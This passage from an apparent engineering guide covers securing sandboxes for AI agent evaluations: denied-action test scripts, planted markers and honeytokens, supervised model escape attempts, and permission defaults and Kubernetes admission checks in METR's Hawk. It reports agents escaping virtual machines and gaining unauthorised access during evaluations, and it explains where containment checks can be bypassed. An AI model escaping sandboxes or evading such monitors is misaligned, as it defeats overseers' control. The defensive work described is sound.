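  if "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1 </dev/null
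  then echo "ALLOWED  $label"
  else echo "denied   $label"
  fi
}
try "run as root"              test "$(id -u)" -eq 0
try "use sudo"                 sudo -n true
try "mount a file system"      mount -t tmpfs none /mnt
try "change system programs"   touch /usr/bin/sandbox-test
try "list the grader's files"  ls /grader
try "see a Docker socket"      test -S /var/run/docker.sock
try "look up an outside name"  getent hosts "$OUTSIDE_HOST"
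try "open an outside page"     curl -fs --max-time 5 "$OUTSIDE_HOST"
```

Every line should begin with `denied`. For other tasks, the evaluator should change the list to match the profile. The web service container, for instance, legitimately runs as root.

A denial can be misleading, because the script also prints `denied` when a program such as `curl` is missing from the image. The evaluator should therefore run the script once in a permissive copy of the container, on a disposable virtual machine with no secrets. Every line there should begin with `ALLOWED`, and any check that still prints `denied` isn't testing the container's restrictions.

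The reference solution and the grader have to pass in the same sandbox. Otherwise, a container where nothing works would get a perfect result. A solvable task also makes an escape less likely. Anthropic observes that agents often look for other routes when they can't complete a task as intended.

### Planting markers outside the sandbox

The script tests only the routes its author thought of. Evaluators can detect leaks through other routes by planting a unique string somewhere the agent should never reach, such as root's home directory on the host. If the string appears in a transcript, the sandbox has leaked, even if the route is unknown.

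```sh
marker=$(openssl rand -hex 16)
echo "$marker" | sudo tee /root/sandbox-marker >/dev/null
# run the evaluation, then:
grep -rl "$marker" /srv/transcripts
```

The last command lists every transcript that contains the marker and should print nothing. Using a different marker for each location, such as the grader's container, the harness's settings and a neighbouring sandbox, shows which location leaked. Markers should also be new for each run, as in Escape's experiment.

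Searching transcripts misses an agent that reads the marker without printing it, or that encodes it before printing it. The host's audit log can record every time a program opens the file, which covers both cases.

A marker can also be a honeytoken, a fake credential that sets off an alarm when somebody tries to use it. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines honeytokens with automatic checks that run while the model works, so that the system can stop an agent that has left its sandbox as well as record the escape. Evaluators should keep honeytokens outside the sandbox, because a file of tempting credentials in the working directory changes the task, and an agent can open it without escaping.

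### Asking a model to break out

Scripts and markers can't find a flaw that requires several steps. For that, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test attack the sandbox before the evaluation begins:

1. Put the whole sandbox inside a virtual machine with no internet access, on a computer that holds no other work or credentials. Replace any default passwords and keys.
2. Have the model read the configuration and list possible weaknesses.
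3. Ask the model to escape, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. Someone should supervise closely.
4. Give the same model the same prompt in a container with one known misconfiguration.
5. Fix what it finds, rebuild the sandbox and start again.

Step 4 isn't part of Anthropic's advice, but without it a failed escape is hard to interpret, because the model may not have tried. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens in 92.3% of its failed runs, and it often questioned whether it had permission. If a model can't or won't escape a privileged container, its failure to escape a hardened one isn't evidence that the hardened container is secure.

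The separate computer in step 1 matters because Dinaburg's agent escaped from its virtual machine three times. The third escape came after he had updated the host's kernel and rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code.

The table of confidence limits shows how many attempts to make. At Escape's budget of $2 per attempt, 59 attempts cost at most $118 and could support a claim that this model, with this budget, escapes less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 attempts and up to $598. For a sandbox that will run one routine coding task, the script and a few markers are probably enough. A suite that asks models to attack systems justifies hundreds of attempts, including some with much larger budgets.

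### When to repeat the tests

A passing result applies only to the sandbox version and model tested. Tests that need few resources can run every time, while more demanding ones can run only after a change that might affect their results.

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| start of every run | the script of denied actions, with a new marker |
| change to the permission profile, image or harness | also the reference solution, the grader and the check of settings from the host |
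| update to the kernel, Docker or the hardened runtime | all of the above, and a set of escape attempts |
| new model, or a much larger token budget | escape attempts with that model and budget |
| change to a service that the sandbox may use | attempts to write to the service and to reach outside hosts through it |

The harness should not start the agent if the script prints `ALLOWED` for anything the profile forbids. Evaluators also have to decide before a run who will stop it if an alarm goes off. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, eleven days before the agents began their new attempt to get out, but the evaluation continued.

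## Task-by-task permissions or one permissive default

An audit produces a permission profile for one task, but a suite can contain hundreds of tasks. Evaluators can give every task the same broad permissions (the permissive default), start every task with the same narrow permissions and record an exception for each one that needs more, or write a separate profile for each task.

Docker starts containers as root with 14 capabilities, so a team that makes no decision gets something close to a permissive default. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) audited 12 security-testing agents and found that the host could be compromised in 10, often through excess container permissions. However, three of those 10 had no sandbox.

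Storing a separate permission profile for each task is easy, but working out what each profile should contain takes much longer. In Harbor, an evaluation framework from the team behind Terminal-Bench, each task has a configuration file that can name the agent's user account.

### An example with 200 tasks

A hypothetical suite has 200 tasks, each run five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. Twelve of the tasks each need one grant beyond the strict default: seven need internet access, three need the NET_RAW capability to capture packets, and two need a writable host directory for very large outputs.

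Agreeing on a default for the whole suite takes four hours of staff time, and auditing one task takes two. Running all 200 reference solutions under the strict default happens overnight and takes no staff time. It identifies ten of the twelve tasks that need an extra permission. In the other two, the reference solution works without the permission, but agents use a different legitimate approach that requires it, so all ten of their runs fail.

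Separate profiles cause those ten failures too. They also withhold permissions that the strict default allows, such as write access to system directories. If two of the five runs in each of ten other tasks take a legitimate approach that needs one of these permissions, another 20 runs fail and staff have to repeat 12 audits.

| | Permissive default | Strict default with exceptions | Separate profiles |
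|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one of the three grants | 200 | 12 | 12 |
| Grants held by tasks that don't need them | 588 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff hours | 4 | 4 + 12 × 2 = 28 | (200 + 12) × 2 = 424 |
| Runs that fail for lack of a permission | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The permissive default has to give every task all three grants, so the suite has 600 grants but needs only 12. Each of the 12 tasks that need a grant also receives two it doesn't need.

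The strict default takes 24 extra hours of work and removes all 588 unneeded grants. Separate profiles take another 396 hours, about ten working weeks, and remove only what the strict default still allows. The extra work can be worthwhile for a task that handles credentials or runs untrusted code, but rarely is for a whole suite.

The comparison depends heavily on how strict the default is. Under Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy, 39 of the 89 original reference solutions failed. At that rate, 88 of the 200 tasks would need an audit, and the strict default would take 180 hours to introduce. A default that lets root keep a few of its powers is less safe but takes much less work to introduce.

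Ten failed runs out of 1,000 lower the suite's score by at most one percentage point, and 30 lower it by at most three. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of the same benchmark can differ by as much, so nobody is likely to notice the failures from the score. The failures still matter if the two affected tasks are the only ones that measure some ability.

### How Hawk applies a strict default

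Hawk has two isolation levels, standard and strict. An *evaluation set*, a group of tasks launched together, runs at the standard level unless the person launching it or the platform's operator chooses strict. Standard sandboxes start without internet access, host mounts or SYS_ADMIN, so the default isn't fully permissive. But the agent usually works in an ordinary container, and the task's own files set its network access.

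If Hawk can't apply one of the strict level's controls, it doesn't start the evaluation set and reports which setting is responsible. This happens, for example, when a task includes its own DNS server or the platform has no hardened runtime installed. Hawk doesn't fall back to an ordinary container, whereas containerd 1.6 ignores a request for user mapping and carries on. Most of these errors occur before any task has run, so METR advises launching one small run before the whole set.

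Network access is an exception. If the evaluation set lists the hosts that its tasks may reach, that list replaces each task's own list, and Hawk drops any host that appears only in a task's list, without raising an error. Leaving out a host that a task needs makes the sandbox too restrictive, which can spoil a score but doesn't expose the host machine.

Each task's entry in the set can raise the isolation level but can't lower it, so a strict set can't contain a standard task. This rule covers only the isolation level. In one of METR's own examples, a strict set allows no internet access, but one task's entry grants full access. Reviewers should therefore read every entry as well as the `strict` line at the top.

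At the strict level, only the person launching the set can grant a task internet access. This usefully separates the author, who wants the task to work, from the person who accepts the risk, though in a small team they may be the same person.

Some exceptions can't apply to a single task, such as allowing web-search tools that run on a model provider's servers. METR advises treating these tools as network access. A Hawk operator can block them for strict sets, but the setting that allows them again covers the whole set, because all its tasks share one access token. If only one task needs web search, that task should run in its own set.

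Hawk also accepts only settings on an approved list, which task authors can't extend. If an upgrade adds a new setting to Kubernetes or to the sandbox template, Hawk rejects any task that uses it until someone has reviewed it. A list of forbidden settings would have let the new one through. Hawk also rejects unclear values such as `privileged: yes` instead of interpreting them.

Hawk rejects Inspect's `local` sandbox at both levels. That sandbox provides no isolation, because the agent's commands would run as the harness's user, with access to the harness's files and credentials.

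### Why the final check must sit outside the harness

The harness is a convenient place to check a task's settings, because it reads the task's files and can explain what is wrong with them. Hawk does check them there, but METR says this check "contributes no security guarantee against malicious runner code". (The runner is Hawk's harness.)

A task's own tools and scorers also run in the harness, so their code can bypass these checks and request a container directly from Kubernetes. A task author might do this to save time, without knowing about the checks.

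Hawk therefore checks each pod twice:

1. The harness compares the task's settings with the allowed list and reports any mistakes.
2. The harness, or any code running in it, sends a request for a pod to the Kubernetes API server, the program that receives every request to the cluster.
3. Other software in the cluster may change the request. A job scheduler, for example, adds its own notes.
4. The API server checks the final version and rejects it if it breaks the rules.

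A check before step 3 would miss anything that other software added. The final check also covers replacement pods, helper containers, and debugging containers that someone adds later. It identifies sandboxes by the name of their Kubernetes namespace (a named section of the cluster, unrelated to the kernel's namespaces), so changing a pod's labels doesn't weaken it.

The API server applies both Kubernetes' standard Baseline rules and Hawk's own rules. METR's *Security* describes one exception, for evaluation sets that send unrestricted internet traffic through the machines hosting their sandboxes. For these sets, violations of the Baseline rules only produce warnings and log entries, but Hawk's own rules still apply and allow only Nitro microVMs.

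This final check enforces only a minimum, not the whole strict level. It doesn't require a hardened runtime or an ordinary user, so code that took over the harness could give a strict task a standard sandbox. Such code could also change the network rules and storage in its own part of the cluster. METR says preventing this would require separate checks on those resources and a trusted record of what each task should have.

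*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) applies an older computer security principle, *complete mediation*, to agents. The system checks every attempted access when it happens instead of relying on a broad grant made at the start. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the evaluation environment.

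A team that runs plain Docker on one machine has no API server to do the final check. The team can instead write a small launcher and make it the only program, apart from administrators' tools, that may contact the Docker service. The harness sends the launcher a task name, and the launcher looks up that task's profile and starts the container. The launcher must run under a different account from the harness, and the harness's account must not belong to the `docker` group.

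### Moving from warnings to refusals

If evaluators turn on refusals for an existing suite without preparation, every task that breaks the rules stops at once. Kubernetes can report violations first. These labels make it warn whoever submits a pod that breaks the Baseline rules, and record the violation in its audit log:

```text
kubectl label namespace eval-sandboxes \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn=baseline \
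  pod-security.kubernetes.io/audit=baseline
```

METR's advice for its own rules suggests the following order:

1. Run typical tasks from launch to clean-up with warnings on.
2. Check the pods that are already running. The audit log covers only requests, so a pod that nobody changes never appears in it.
3. Fix the cause of each violation, or record an exception.
4. Finish cleaning up any old pods that break the rules. Under Hawk's rules, refusals apply to changes as well as to new pods, and they can prevent an old job from finishing.
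5. Turn on refusals, repeat the typical tasks and investigate anything that fails.

For step 2, this command lists running pods that break the Baseline rules, without changing anything:

```text
kubectl label --dry-run=server --overwrite namespace eval-sandboxes \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=baseline
```

Running the command again without `--dry-run=server` makes the cluster reject new pods that violate the Baseline rules. Hawk also pins the version of these rules so that a Kubernetes upgrade doesn't change them unnoticed.

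A task that needs something the Baseline rules forbid, such as a host mount, requires a separate namespace with its own rules. Loosening the shared namespace's rules would loosen them for all the other tasks.

Hawk introduced another check in the same way. Its token broker, the service that gives jobs their storage credentials, can require each job to prove its identity. By default, a job without valid proof may still get credentials if its user has sufficient rights. The broker counts each such case and records the reason. Once an operator turns on enforcement, the broker refuses these jobs.

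METR advises operators to look at the reasons before they switch. A steady count of "error" usually means the broker is misconfigured. "Mismatch" is never harmless, because it means someone requested a job's credentials without holding that job's identity token. An operator who looked only at the total could miss a single mismatch among hundreds of errors.

A warning period should have an end date, because the excess permissions remain in place until it ends and people soon stop reading warnings that have no consequences.

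### Predicting permissions from a task's description

Separate profiles would be much more attractive if software could generate them. If an audit took 15 minutes instead of two hours, the 212 audits in the example would take 53 hours.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested in September whether the permissions a task needs can be predicted automatically. A language model generated 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments. Each description is labelled with which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

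Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3 for high risk, 2 for medium or 1 for low, and measured a task's exposure by adding up the weights of its permissions. Four permissions are high-risk, eight medium and three low, so a task with all 15 has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

| What each task received | Average exposure removed | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| all 15 permissions | 0 | 0% |
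| its department's permissions | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| its department's permissions, narrowed by the model's prediction | 26.15 | 84.4% |

Limits for each department removed about a quarter of the exposure, and limits for each task removed most of it. But this measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The model's predictions alone denied something necessary in 21% of tasks, and adding the department limits raised this to 23%. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate for the combination could be from about 16% to 32%.

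Noyan decided before the experiment that a system fit for use should deny a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that are correct, averaged over the 15 permissions. No configuration met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested for comparison, reduced denials of necessary permissions to 10% of tasks at its loosest setting, but its precision fell to 0.70.

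The system also had rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. These rules never removed anything from the small model's predictions at the recommended setting. When Noyan applied them directly to the departments' broad permissions, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Most of those tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair, but their department's list contained both.

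The study also used only descriptions of legitimate work, so it doesn't show what happens if an attacker writes a misleading one. It used the same six departments for training and testing. No agent attempted the tasks, so the results show how well the predictions matched the labels, not how many tasks would have failed.

If the 23% rate applied to the example suite, 46 of the 200 tasks would lack something they need. The rate may well not apply, because predicting database access differs from predicting capabilities and mounts. Evaluators also have an advantage over Noyan's fictional company because they can run the reference solution before any agent starts. A predicted profile could therefore be a useful first draft for an audit.

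Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, point out that permissions estimated for a task can be too narrow or too broad. Their proposal, published in October, lets permissions change while the agent works. The agent starts with a small set and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds that its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget, and the agent sees the price of each option before it chooses:

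cost per minute = *s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over everything borrowed

Here *w* measures how powerful a permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor *s* depends on how many of three things the session has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things outside. It is 1.5 with one and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third whatever the budget.

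Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, and now tries to read a private repository. That would give it two of the three, so reading uses 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 units a minute. If the agent then follows instructions in a malicious bug report and tries to publish the private code, the system blocks the attempt, even after the agent has given up its access to that code.

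The proposal hasn't been tested with real agents. Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack in which the agent used up its budget after borrowing eight private repositories, but they say the simulation isn't empirical evidence. Whether agents would take notice of the prices is an open question. A budget also limits how long an agent has access, which doesn't help much if the agent can leak a secret in seconds.

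Both papers concern agents' tools and credentials more than containers. A service can withdraw a credential while an agent works, but Docker normally fixes a container's capabilities and mounts at launch. The rule about combinations applies better to containers, because internet access, a sensitive dataset and untrusted files are more dangerous in one sandbox than in three separate ones. A reviewer should therefore look at all of a task's exceptions together.

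### The case for a permissive default

A permissive default takes little work. In the example, it takes four hours, compared with 28 for the strict default, and needs almost no upkeep. But excess permissions can create work later, because they don't cause errors that would reveal them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found its three cases of unauthorised access by reviewing old transcripts. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the review covered 141,006 runs, and the incidents involved six of them. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when it checked its logs after OpenAI's disclosure. These incidents involved network access, but a container with too many capabilities would be just as hard to notice.

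This reply is weak for a small suite that runs once on a disposable machine with no credentials, because the benefits may never justify the 24 extra hours.

A permissive default also breaks fewer tasks. Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy lowered success rates, but mostly on tasks whose original reference solution had also failed, so an audit would have flagged them in advance. Hawk's strict level is much looser, and most tasks run under it unchanged.

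However, METR doesn't say how many tasks "most" is, and the reply depends on having reference solutions. An open-ended research task may have none, or may have hundreds of legitimate approaches. For such tasks, pilot runs in a permissive sandbox are probably the only practical way to find out which permissions agents need.

The most serious argument for a permissive default is that restrictions can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model fails an evaluation only because it couldn't install a program, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. Someone misusing the model at home can then give it root and an open network. METR (2024) warned that it is hard to set an upper limit on what a model might achieve with clever prompting and tools, and that users of a widely deployed model may try many approaches.

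An agent with excess permissions may score too high if it can reach the answers, and a permissive default doesn't show which scores are affected. When a strict sandbox blocks an agent, it usually leaves a record, so evaluators can repeat that run with the missing permission.

This doesn't catch agents that never try the blocked action. If the result will inform a decision about releasing a model, evaluators should run at least a sample of tasks both ways and report both scores. The permissive runs should take place in a virtual machine that holds no credentials or answers and can reach only the real systems the task requires. This keeps most of the benefit of broad permissions, since the agent can have root and install what it likes without access to anything valuable.

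AISI's June 2026 engineering playbook similarly describes "matching containment to the risk of the work." Its sandboxing toolkit leaves the choice of safeguards to senior owners and technical leads, who decide case by case, according to AISI. A strict default with exceptions is the best starting point for a large suite on shared machines. A permissive default is reasonable when the whole machine is disposable.

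### Expiry and re-audit of exceptions

An exception usually outlives its reason. The author may rebuild the image so that the task no longer needs the grant, but the task still passes with it, so nobody has a reason to look. Each exception should therefore have a record with an expiry date:

```yaml
task: capture-login-packets
grant: NET_RAW capability
reason: tcpdump fails with "operation not permitted"
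owner: network-tasks team
approved_by: sandbox reviewer
image: sha256 digest of the audited image
model_reviewed: newest model at the time of approval
expires: 2027-03-05
```

Parkinson and colleagues limit how long an agent may hold a borrowed permission by dividing a fixed period by the permission's power, so an agent may hold read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20. The same rule could set expiry dates for exceptions. With a fixed period of 180 days, a read-only host mount with a weight of 1 would last 180 days, a writable one with a weight of 3 would last 60, and privileged mode with a weight of 9 would last 20. The weights are a matter of judgement, but people would review the most dangerous grants most often.

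When an exception expires, the harness should refuse to start the task and report which exception expired. If it removed the grant and ran the task anyway, the agent would fail and its score would be wrong. Sending the owner a reminder two weeks earlier helps prevent a missed expiry date from blocking an evaluation.

At renewal, the reviewer first runs the reference solution without the grant. If it passes, the exception can probably be removed, unless the record lists a different legitimate solution that needs it. An automated job could run this test every week on all 12 exceptions in the example suite. Without such a test, reviewers may approve everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests.

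A change to the image should trigger the same test immediately. A new package version may need a system call that the old one didn't, or may no longer need root. If 50 of the 200 images change in a year, separate profiles would require 50 new audits, or 100 hours. Under the strict default, a machine can rerun the 50 reference solutions. People would spend around six hours on the roughly three tasks with exceptions, plus time on any new failures.

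A new model needs a different kind of review, because the image and the reference solution haven't changed. AISI warns that more advanced agents could find and exploit weaknesses in their sandboxes, and some weaknesses that no model could exploit in SandboxEscapeBench's first results went unexploited for only about two months. The reviewer should look for exceptions approved because no earlier model could exploit them. The new model may also solve tasks in ways that earlier models didn't, so the reviewer should check permission denials in its first runs before anyone publishes the scores.

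If many tasks need the same exception, the default itself may need to change. Parkinson and colleagues suggest proposing a new default to the owner when a large enough share of recent tasks has temporarily used the same permission, and proposing the removal of permissions that no task has used. They add that frequent use shows a need for a permission but doesn't show that holding it permanently is safe. If 40 tasks need internet access only to install the same few packages, adding those packages to the image removes the need for 40 exceptions without changing the default.
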